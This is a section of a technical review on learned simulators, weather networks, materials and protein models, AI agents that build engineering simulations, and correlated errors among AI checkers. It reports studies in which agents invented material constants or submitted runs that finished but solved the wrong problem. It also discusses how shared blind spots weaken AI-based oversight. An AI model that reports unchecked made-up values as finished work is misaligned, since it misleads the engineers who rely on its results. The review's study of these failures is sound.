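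The failures matter more when running the solver in the new conditions takes too much computation, as with turbulent air at a Reynolds number of a billion. The designer then can't easily produce new training examples or check the network's answer. NOVA might help, because it needs the equation but no new solutions. But Wei and colleagues tested it only on two-dimensional problems, and their channel flows had a Reynolds number of 500.

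A model that successfully imitates a simulation can also be wrong about the real object. Mousavi and colleagues assumed that the flow in the box was steady and two-dimensional. In experiments in the 1980s, Koseff and Street found that the flow in a real box at a Reynolds number of about 3,200 contains extra vortices that vary along the box's length. A two-dimensional simulation can't produce these, so a PINN that matched the 1982 solution perfectly would still miss them. The designer could fix this by switching to the three-dimensional equations, which are well known, but switching wouldn't help with an effect that is missing from every equation the designer has.

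Adapting a network to an incomplete equation could remove a real effect that the network had learned. Suppose engineers trained NOVA on measurements of a machine in which friction mattered, but their PDE left friction out. The network's patterns might reflect the friction, but the last step would combine them to best fit an equation without it. To keep the effect, the engineers would have to fit the last layer to measurements as well, or work out the missing term and add it to the PDE.

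## Learned simulators compared with measurements

Weather is the best-studied case of testing a learned simulator against measurements instead of a solver's output, because forecasters can check a three-day forecast three days later. Researchers have also compared learned models with measurements of minerals, new crystals and proteins, though with much less data.

### Weather on ordinary days

A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and computes later states from equations for air, heat and water. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what many regard as the leading program of this kind. It also runs an ensemble, a set of 50 simulations with slightly different starting states, to show how uncertain the forecast is.

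A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and repeats the step on its own output. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which uses a physics model to fill the gaps between observations.

On average the networks are now more accurate. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles from two Google DeepMind models with ECMWF's ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error score was 25% lower than ECMWF's, and WeatherGen's was 17% lower. A simple statistical correction, fitted to ECMWF's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, lowered ECMWF's score by 14%, so some of that gain is easy to get.

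### Storms stronger than any in training

Good average scores are weak evidence about rare events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation directly by controlling a network's training data. They trained some copies of the weather model FourCastNet on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For other copies, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a third group, they removed the same amount of data at random from moments without strong cyclones.

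All the copies then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. The copies trained on strong cyclones did fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the copies trained without any, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than anything in their training data, these copies weakened it. They were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones, so the fault would not have shown up in the usual scores.

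The training data still included low pressures, because storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour. Strong cyclones in other oceans were much more useful for training. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific, the network forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as the fully trained version, and it did much better overall than the copies that had seen no strong cyclones anywhere. The network could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to those in another, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

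We might hope to catch such failures with known physics. Except near the ground, the wind in a cyclone nearly balances the pressure:

g · dZ/dr = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f the Coriolis parameter, which accounts for the Earth's rotation. At a latitude of 20 degrees, with a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, the surface has to rise by about 5.4 metres for each kilometre outwards. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The versions trained on strong cyclones violated it about as badly as those that weren't, so this check could not have been used to distinguish the better forecasts from the worse ones.

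The network lacked examples, which need not come from measurements. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating extreme storms with a physics-based model and adding them to the training data. Learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones, so they could help predict which simulations are likely to produce an extreme storm and are worth continuing. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until the simulated storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012). Its lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They offer such storms partly as training data.

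Researchers can't check a simulated storm against a real one that hasn't happened. But they could remove the real Category 3–5 cyclones from the training data, replace them with simulated ones, and test the network on the ones they removed. If the network passed, more computation with known physics would have repaired the failure.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar weakness in three other networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They counted a heat record whenever the temperature at a place exceeded every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020, although one heatwave could produce many of them at neighbouring places.

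Zhang and colleagues found that the networks were mostly more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single simulation, across all days. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at nearly all lead times. The networks' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The networks also tended to miss the same records, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation.

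Wessel and colleagues think much of the apparent problem comes from the comparison. Developers often train networks that give a single forecast, such as GraphCast, to minimize squared error, which teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 40°C, and the record is 39°C. The expected squared error of a forecast g is

½(g − 36)² + ½(g − 40)²

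which is smallest at 38°C. The network therefore won't forecast a record, even though the chance of one is 50%. A single physics simulation gives a possible outcome, such as 36°C or 40°C, so it will sometimes forecast the record. If we look only at days when records fell, it has an advantage that has nothing to do with extrapolation.

ECMWF's own forecasts support this explanation. For records set in 2022, HRES was warmer than the ensemble average more than 80% of the time, although both use the same physics. To avoid the bias from picking days by what happened, Zhang and colleagues also chose cases in which GraphCast and HRES both forecast a record, and HRES still did better. This removed the bias, but the test still compares an average with a single possible outcome.

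Comparing ensembles with ensembles is fairer. The middle column below uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
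| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction missed about as few records as the networks did, but it predicted too many. Records occurred 0.72 times as often as it predicted, compared with 0.97 times for WeatherNext 2 and 1.48 times for the uncorrected ensemble.

The result partly depends on which heat records we count. The table uses ECMWF's operational analysis, which is newer and more detailed than ERA5. The analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the networks did worse than ECMWF's ensemble on some measures. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The networks again did better than the ensemble, by 7–10% three days ahead and 16–19% three and a half days ahead, though they still missed about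 half of the stations' records. The operational analysis and ERA5 both use the station readings, so this check isn't completely independent.

This evidence covers only temperature in a single year, and Wessel and colleagues say it doesn't rule out trouble with extrapolation. A local heat record is also an easier test than an unprecedented cyclone. 40°C was a record for London in July 2022, but global training data include many days that hot elsewhere. If what a network learns about one place carries over to others, as it did between oceans, the networks could do well on local records and still fail on a storm stronger than any in their training data.

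Cyclones remain harder for the newer models too. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. FGN forecast the storms' positions better than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But FGN and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, both made the peak winds too weak, while ECMWF's peak winds were within 10% of the reference on average.

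The networks trained on ERA5 and then on the more detailed analysis, but their winds remained closer to ERA5's. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds, so the networks may have learned this error from it. The relationship between wind and pressure was more realistic, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 for the reference. But matching this correlation is a much looser test than satisfying the balance that FourCastNet violated.

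### Why weather is a favourable case

A weather network can train on about 57,000 snapshots of the atmosphere, one every six hours from 1979 to 2017, and the planet it forecasts for is the one those snapshots describe. No such record exists for a jet engine that hasn't been built yet.

Forecasters can also correct mistakes quickly. Two years of past errors were enough to fit the statistical correction in the table. But an engineer who predicts how a bridge will behave after a hundred years can't wait that long to check the prediction.

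Each forecast also starts from a state based on new observations, which limits how far the network's own errors can build up. ECMWF uses its physics model to turn scattered observations into that starting state, as it did to produce ERA5. The success of learned weather models therefore shows how well a network can perform with plentiful measurements and good physics, but it is a poor guide to how a network would perform without them.

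### Forces between atoms

A learned force model predicts the force on each atom in a material from the positions of its neighbours. A program moves the atoms slightly according to these forces, recalculates the forces, and repeats. Developers usually train these models on results from density functional theory (DFT), the approximate quantum method described earlier, and test them against more DFT results. In *UniFFBench* (2025), Mannan, Bihani and colleagues instead compared six models with measurements of about 1,500 minerals.

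The comparison first tested whether a simulation could run for 50 trillionths of a second without breaking down or ending with an error above 100%. Two networks, ORB and MatterSim, passed for every mineral, while two others failed on more than 85% of them. Small initial errors in energy and force did little to predict which simulations would fail.

Even the four most stable networks had average density errors above the 2–3% that Mannan and colleagues consider acceptable. The errors were typically two to three times as large for disordered minerals, in which different elements randomly occupy the same kind of position. DFT datasets contain few such materials.

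Stiffness was even harder to predict. It depends on how the force changes as an atom moves, so a network can predict forces well but stiffness badly. Suppose the true force rises by 1 unit with each small step an atom takes, and the network's forces are always within 0.5 units of the true ones. After a hundred steps, the error in the force is at most 0.5%, but the stiffness calculated over the first step could be anywhere from 0 to 2, when the true value is 1. ORB was among the best networks on density, but its errors on the measured components of stiffness were above 80%.

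More training data improved stability much more than accuracy. UMA, a newer network trained on about 500 million structures, completed every simulation but had a density error of 5.3%. Its average error for Young's modulus, the E in the beam equation, was 79%. If E for the ASME beam were 79% too high, the computed drop with a rigid clamp would be 7.3 mm instead of 13.0 mm. An engineer can avoid that error by measuring E in a pull test on a sample of the metal.

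Mannan and colleagues blame bias in the training data and suggest training the networks on stiffness as well as energies and forces. That would take more DFT calculations but no new measurements. Some of the error may come from DFT itself, though, and training on more DFT results can't remove that part.

### Crystals proposed by AI

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classified about 380,000 of them as stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. These figures don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the crystals.

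The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, provides a better test because it started with a list of targets. In 17 days it tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, and its creators reported 41 successes. The lab identified its products automatically from how they scattered X-rays.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that this automatic analysis was unreliable and that the lab had discovered no new materials. The calculations had put each element in its own place in the crystal, but the critics thought elements probably shared places at random in many of the real products, which would make them known disordered compounds.

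Gerbrand Ceder, one of the lab's leaders, defended its results but agreed that a person could analyze the samples better, according to Chemistry World. In *Author Correction* (January 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged the concerns about identification and novelty. They explained that "novel" had meant new to their prediction system, not necessarily new to science. After people reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, the count fell to 36 successes out of 57 targets, with four other products still uncertain.

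Making 63% of the targets is still a good result for an automated laboratory. Most of the correction came from reading old measurements more carefully, which a superhuman designer should be good at. The four uncertain products would probably need a different kind of measurement.

### Drug molecules in altered pockets

Many drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the small molecule's position together. Given the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its measured position in over 93% of cases on a standard test, compared with about 60% for a conventional physics-based program.

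Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such models' predictions would change if the pocket stopped working. They changed the 11 amino acids in the protein CDK2 that touch ATP, the molecule it holds. In one version they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, and in another with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. In a third they replaced each amino acid with a very different one.

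All four co-folding models still put ATP in its old place after the glycine change. They adapted somewhat to the bulky amino acids but remained strongly biased towards the old pocket and sometimes made atoms overlap. Three of the models also kept a drug molecule in nearly the same place in altered versions of MEK1, another protein, which hadn't been in their training data.

Masters and colleagues then made the same three kinds of change to 285 protein–molecule pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of the molecules correctly in the original proteins. After the changes, it still put 42–52% in the original position.

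Nobody measured the altered proteins. As a baseline for CDK2, Masters and colleagues used a slower physics simulation, which gave these probabilities that ATP would stay in the pocket:

| Pocket | Chance that ATP stays |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| All glycine | 42% |
| All phenylalanine | 0% |
| Very different amino acids | 0% |

By this standard, the models' predictions for the glycine pocket weren't clearly wrong, but the other two tests are strong evidence that the models rely on something besides the forces in the pocket. The models search for related proteins, and the search probably returns mostly the same ones after only 11 changes.

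Another test shows why the baseline matters. Masters and colleagues gradually altered a glucose molecule so that it would bind less well to its protein. After the first change, Chai-1 moved the molecule out of the protein's pocket, which they describe as the expected response. But in their simulation, the molecule had an 81% chance of staying in the pocket after the first change and only a 6% chance after the second. Chai-1 seems to have moved it too early, while the other three models correctly left it there at first.

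The models can still be useful for drug discovery despite these unusual inputs. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes earlier trials in which researchers searched for new binding molecules with AlphaFold 2's predicted structures and with measured ones. Both approaches found similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality. Someone designing new proteins would have more reason to worry, because the related proteins in the database might be misleading.

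Masters and colleagues recommend checking important predictions with physics simulations or experiments, and building more physics into the models. The models may also need different training examples. Researchers can measure where a molecule sits in a protein only if it binds, so structure databases contain very few examples of molecules failing to bind. Physics simulations could supply many more, but someone would have to make and test some of the altered proteins to check the simulations.

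## How well AI agents build conventional simulations

An engineer who doubts a learned simulator can check it against a conventional solver, and AI agents now do much of the work of setting that solver up. Researchers may call an agent successful because its program ran to the end, solved the right equations with the right inputs, or gave an answer that matched a measurement the agent hadn't seen. In six studies from 2026, the agents usually produced programs that ran, but they solved the intended problem less reliably. None of the studies reports an agent predicting an unseen measurement.

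### From a request to a report

Suppose someone sends an agent a drawing of an aluminium bracket and asks whether the bracket can carry 500 newtons when bolted to a wall. The agent writes a script that describes the shape and material, fixes some surfaces in place, applies the load to others and divides the shape into a mesh. It then runs the solver, finds the highest stress in the output and writes a report. If the solver stops with an error, the agent reads the message, changes the script and tries again.

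Each simplification the agent makes can leave some physics unmodeled. It may hold the bolted surface rigidly, although real bolts stretch and slip. It may also leave out the small rounding at the bracket's inside corner, which makes the corner perfectly sharp. In a linear calculation, the stress there keeps rising as the mesh gets finer and never converges.

The agent may also enter the wrong material. The common aluminium alloy 6061 begins to bend permanently at about 55 megapascals when soft and about 275 when hardened. If the drawing lists only "6061", the agent has to guess which form is meant or ask. A linear solver uses neither number and assumes the metal always springs back, so using it for a severe overload would extend that assumption beyond the range where it holds.

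A mesh that is too coarse at a corner causes numerical error, as it did in the design of the Sleipner A platform, and the language model that built the simulation may miss the error when it reviews its own work.

### Programs that finish

*CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that writes scripts for MAPDL, a finite element program. The agent was given 50 problems with simple shapes such as beams, plates and cylinders. Thirty-five involved a steady load, ten vibration and five heat. All were linear, with small deformations. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and attempted each problem three times.

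The agent completed 93% of the runs when it could read the error log and rewrite a failed script, compared with 69% when it had only one attempt. But a run only had to produce one picture of the results to count as complete. Two people also rated the output from 0 to 4. One gave an average of 3.59, and the other typically scored it 0.3 to 0.5 points lower.

A picture of a simulation's results can look right despite a serious mistake. If the agent enters half the correct stiffness for a beam that sticks out from a wall, the computed deflection doubles, but the stress colours stay the same because the stress depends only on the load and the beam's shape. To catch the error, a rater would have to read the numbers on the deflection scale and know roughly what they should be.

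Some repairs can make the answer worse. Lin and colleagues also tried fixed repair rules, with which 77% of runs completed. One rule doubled the element size when meshing failed. If the error scales with the square of the element size, as it does for the ASME beam, this makes the error about four times as large.

*PDE-Agents* gives a clearer example of a run that finished with wrong physics, from its trial with invented materials. Without the database, the agent completed all ten problems, but for one material with a thermal conductivity of 312 watts per metre per kelvin, it used values between 0.15 and 0.35.

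How much this matters depends on the question. Suppose one face of a slab of thickness L stays at temperature T₁ and the other at T₂. Once the temperatures settle, the temperature at depth x is

T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) · x / L

The conductivity k doesn't appear, so the agent would get the right temperatures even with a value 2,000 times too low. But the heat flowing through each square metre is

k · (T₁ − T₂) / L

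which would also be 2,000 times too low. An engineer who checked only the temperatures would miss the mistake.

In a problem where the temperature changed with time, the made-up values gave a peak of 2,949 kelvin instead of 2,000. The simulated object became hotter than it started, which was physically impossible. A good reasoner could have rejected that result without a measurement, but couldn't have worked out the right conductivity from the material's name. With the database, the agent used the correct values for all three materials.

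*PDE-Agents* also carefully verifies its heat solver. In two problems with known solutions, the error fell with the square of the element size, as theory predicts. In another, the exact temperature was a straight line, which the elements could represent perfectly. These checks are good evidence that the solver works, but they barely test the agent, which can still give a correct solver the wrong conductivity.

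### Solving the intended problem

*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) lists ten sets of test problems for simulation agents, and only two of them compare the results with reference numbers. (CAE is computer-aided engineering, and a harness is the program that lets a language model edit files and run commands.) In FoamBench, the agent sets up a flow in OpenFOAM, an open-source fluid dynamics program, and the computed speeds and pressures must be close to those of a reference run. In FEABench, the agent must calculate one number to within 10%.

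Shi and Zhang gave these problems to four general-purpose coding agents and compared their scores with the published scores of agents built for simulation. The table also includes MCP-SIM, where a program only has to run successfully.

| Number of problems solved | FoamBench (110) | FEABench (15) | MCP-SIM (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent | 97 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 5 | 12 |
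| GPT-5.5 | 102 | 5 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 98 | 3 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 85 | 3 | 12 |

The specialized agents used older language models, so the comparison doesn't show that their extra machinery was useless. Each general-purpose agent was also run only once, and a difference of one or two problems on the smaller sets could be due to chance.

Worked examples contributed a lot to the high FoamBench scores. The benchmark's problems are adapted from OpenFOAM's tutorials, and the agents had to read the most similar tutorial before they began. Without any tutorials, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 89 problems instead of 106. Telling it to reflect on its files before running the solver made no difference.

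FoamBench's instructions also discouraged the agents from using their own judgement. They forbade changing a mesh that "looks too coarse", since a different mesh would make the comparison with the reference fail. An agent that followed this rule would have left Sleipner A's mesh unchanged. The test could allow finer meshes by comparing drag, or the speed at fixed points, which an agent can calculate on any mesh.

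*Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) tests how agents' finished models behave. Its 232 tasks use Modelica, a language for describing systems such as motors and heating plants by their equations. In 50 of them, the agent builds a model from a written brief. A hidden program then simulates the model and checks whether it responds as the brief requires. Wang confirmed that this program accepted a correct model for each task and rejected wrong ones that ran without errors.

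On the 38 hardest model-building tasks, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5, submitted 21 simulation models that ran but behaved wrongly. Wang's own harness, Pufibara, submitted only four with the same language model. Pufibara keeps a list of requirements and records which version of the simulation model each run tested. If the agent changes the simulation model, earlier results no longer count towards the requirements.

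However, Pufibara passed 32 of the 50 building tasks and Claude Code passed 26. Pufibara probably replaced many of the wrong models with more visible failures, such as models that didn't run or tasks it didn't finish in time. That is still useful, because an engineer is less likely to rely on a model that obviously failed. On 132 repair tasks, where the scoring program didn't check behaviour, both harnesses passed at least 124. Wang ran each task only once per harness and language model.

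Good records matter too, because nobody can check a result without the data behind it. In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 30 air flow tasks, most of them about wind around buildings. On each task, the agent could earn up to 60 points for complete and traceable files, and up to 40 for numbers that an independent program could recompute or compare with a reference solution. It scored at least 60 on 28 tasks, but earned points for its numbers on only six.

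Many of these failures had little to do with physics. In one task, the agent ran all three simulations but omitted one simulation's wind data from its list of evidence, so the scoring program couldn't recompute the result.

Qu and colleagues then added WindPilot, a harness that checks the files while the agent is working. The number of tasks that earned points for numerical results rose from six to 17. Clearer instructions and a separate workspace alone hadn't raised the average score, which rose only after the team added the checks and better control of the running time.

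On the task with the missing wind data, WindPilot's review found that the agent had not set the heat flow from the ground as instructed. The agent corrected this, reran all three simulations and scored 85, compared with 60 without WindPilot. Its result had become easier to check but was not necessarily right, since the agent earned none of the last 15 points, which a similar task awards for agreeing with the reference solution.

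Only three of the 30 tasks received full marks with WindPilot. Qu and colleagues computed the reference solutions with OpenFOAM, so even an answer with full marks may not match real wind. Their full collection of 200 tasks includes 20 on physical validation, but none of those was among the 30.

### Fitting a model to real sand

Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, did use a laboratory measurement. They asked agents to reproduce the curve measured in a test that Fukushima and Tatsuoka published in 1984, in which a sample of dense sand was squeezed from above while the pressure on its sides was kept constant. The simulation used 5,000 spheres, which were ten times the size of the real grains.

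The agents could adjust how stiff the contacts were, how easily the spheres slid and rolled, and how tightly they were packed. They had to match the sand's stiffness to within 25%, its peak strength to within 10%, and the rate at which it expanded at that peak to within 0.10 of the measured 0.67. Seven language models made three attempts each, and 20 of the 21 succeeded.

But the agents knew the answers they had to match. A quantity that wasn't among the targets is a better test of how well the fitted models predict. The real sand reached its peak strength after the sample had shortened by 6.3%. In two separate demonstrations, which used different simulation programs, an agent fitted models of the sand that peaked at 5.5% and 3.5%, though both met all three targets. Brake warned that models that fit the same data can disagree about something else.

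None of the six studies shows an agent predicting a measured result it hadn't been given. Han and colleagues could test this by having an agent fit the model at one side pressure and then predict the curve at another before seeing it. Six papers are a small sample, though, and other researchers may have run such a test.

The study contains good evidence that an agent can notice its own mistakes. In one first attempt, the simulated sand was five times too strong and shrank when it should have expanded. The agent checked the recorded side pressure rather than trying to hide the discrepancy by changing the friction. The pressure had risen to six times the intended value because the agent's script had limited the speed of the side walls, which moved too slowly to make room for the expanding sand. The agent discarded the run and raised the limit. It didn't need laboratory data to find this fault,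 because the task specified the side pressure.

Later in the same session, the human modeler loaded an old version of the sample without telling the agent, as a planned test. The agent saw the command in the program's history and worked out that its next run would be unaffected. It also checked its earlier results for damage and added a safeguard to its script.

### Effects that nobody mentioned

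More capable models will probably remove most of the mistakes in these studies. Wrong boundary conditions, missing files and badly chosen constants are set-up errors, and an agent can find many of them by reading and computing. On FoamBench, the strongest of the four models solved 21 more problems than the weakest. WindPilot and Pufibara showed that better harnesses also helped, even with the same language model. None of these improvements required a new physical test.

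These studies are less informative about whether an agent would notice an effect that the task's author overlooked, because in most of the tasks the author had already decided which physics mattered. A high score on these tasks shows that an agent can carry out those decisions.

Suppose a 1999 benchmark had tested agents on simulating people walking across the Millennium Bridge, against a reference solution that included only the vertical force of their steps. An agent that missed the sideways sway would have earned full marks, and one that included it might have lost marks.

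A fairer test would use a real object. Researchers could build a bracket whose bolts slip slightly, give the agent the drawing and the material data, and ask how far the bracket will bend, without mentioning the slipping. The agent would have to give a best estimate and a range, and it could ask for measurements. Researchers could then score its prediction against the real bracket and check whether it had asked about the bolts. The object would have to be new, because a language model may already have read the published results for one like the ASME beam.

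## Shared blind spots and the search for the best-looking design

A designer who doubts one agent's simulation can ask one or many other agents to check it. How much this helps depends on whether the agents miss the same errors.

Suppose five checkers each miss 10% of the flaws in a design. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given flaw is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But suppose a fifth of each checker's misses come from a shared gap, such as an effect that none of them has read about. All five therefore miss the same 2% of flaws. At least one checker catches almost every other flaw, so about 2 flaws in 100 get past all five, 2,000 times as many as if their misses were independent. A hundred checkers with the same gap would do no better, but halving the gap would halve the number of flaws that get through.

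### Programs written separately

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s, because some of them hoped to make programs safer by writing several versions of each one, running them all and accepting the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently by having 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar signals and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

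Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the main trial of a million. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of them. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests.

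About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic, rather than the instructions, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

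In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. In the main trial, at least two programs failed on 429 of the tests, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs that came from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

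Many of the agents had made the same geometry mistake. They needed the smallest circle that encloses three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the first circle has a radius of 1 and the second has a radius of about 5.

Voting still cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including every program from OpenAI's Codex that entered the main trial. A designer who could tell which programmer was best would have gained more by choosing that programmer than by voting.

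Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same language model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking for unconventional solutions barely changed which tests the programs failed.

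They also report that failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, but the number of tests could account for most of the increase. Their score rises with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. A real increase would be worrying for engineering, where extreme conditions often matter most.

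### Language models that agree on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

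Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random picking is too low a baseline for judging how often models fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this using how often other models chose the same wrong answer to each question. Pairs of models still failed together more often than expected.

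Grading mistakes can also make good models appear to get the same questions wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six companies on 41 questions. The average correlation between their results fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after a provisional regrading. On this scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means two models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

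Better models may share a larger proportion of their errors, but they also make fewer errors. Two checkers that miss the same 1% of flaws are as good together as two independent checkers that each miss 10%. The trend is therefore a reason to expect less from adding a second strong checker, not a reason to prefer weaker ones.

We can estimate how much less. If n checkers are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, averaging their judgements reduces the error about as much as averaging those of

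n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent checkers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies when they judged which of two AI answers was better. At that correlation, six models are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2.4.

A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so a designer can still use disagreement among checkers to decide where to look more closely.

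The greater danger is that all the models agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions, but to none of 530 mathematics questions, and counts four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one, all four models made the same assumption about acceleration and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Such errors were few, but they follow the same pattern as the two beam programs that agreed because both assumed a rigid clamp. Arithmetic slips would usually have produced different answers. The benchmarks for simulation agents rarely test for shared assumptions.

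### Looking for checkers that differ

Designers can create diversity deliberately. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways several parts could fail together and then change the design. The engineers had good reason to do this, since an aircraft had recently crashed when one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system with two backups.

A superhuman designer could do the same with its checkers. It could train one on reports of failed machines and another on textbooks. A third, without seeing the original model, could calculate the answer by a different method, like the hand calculation for Sleipner A. A fourth could just list effects that the simulation leaves out.

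The company that built a model is a poor guide to how different it is from other models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two models from different families made more similar errors than two models of different sizes from the same family, though the comparison involved only a few models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and models that anyone can download. Adding the downloadable models brought in more independent evidence but didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

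Tieman and Markou propose a way to measure how different two models are without knowing how either works. They compress the models' written answers separately and then together. If the joint file is much smaller than the two separate files combined, the answers share many patterns. They also correct for how often each character appears. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different averaged 0.086. A designer could use the compression measure to choose its checkers, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance.

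To estimate how large the remaining gap is, the designer could plant known flaws in a design and count how many get past every checker. This works for common flaws, but Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that checkers fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. If two checkers each miss one flaw in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same flaw one time in 100 million. The designer would have to plant hundreds of millions of flaws to confirm that rate. Somebody also has to think of the flaws to plant, so they may not include any from the gap.

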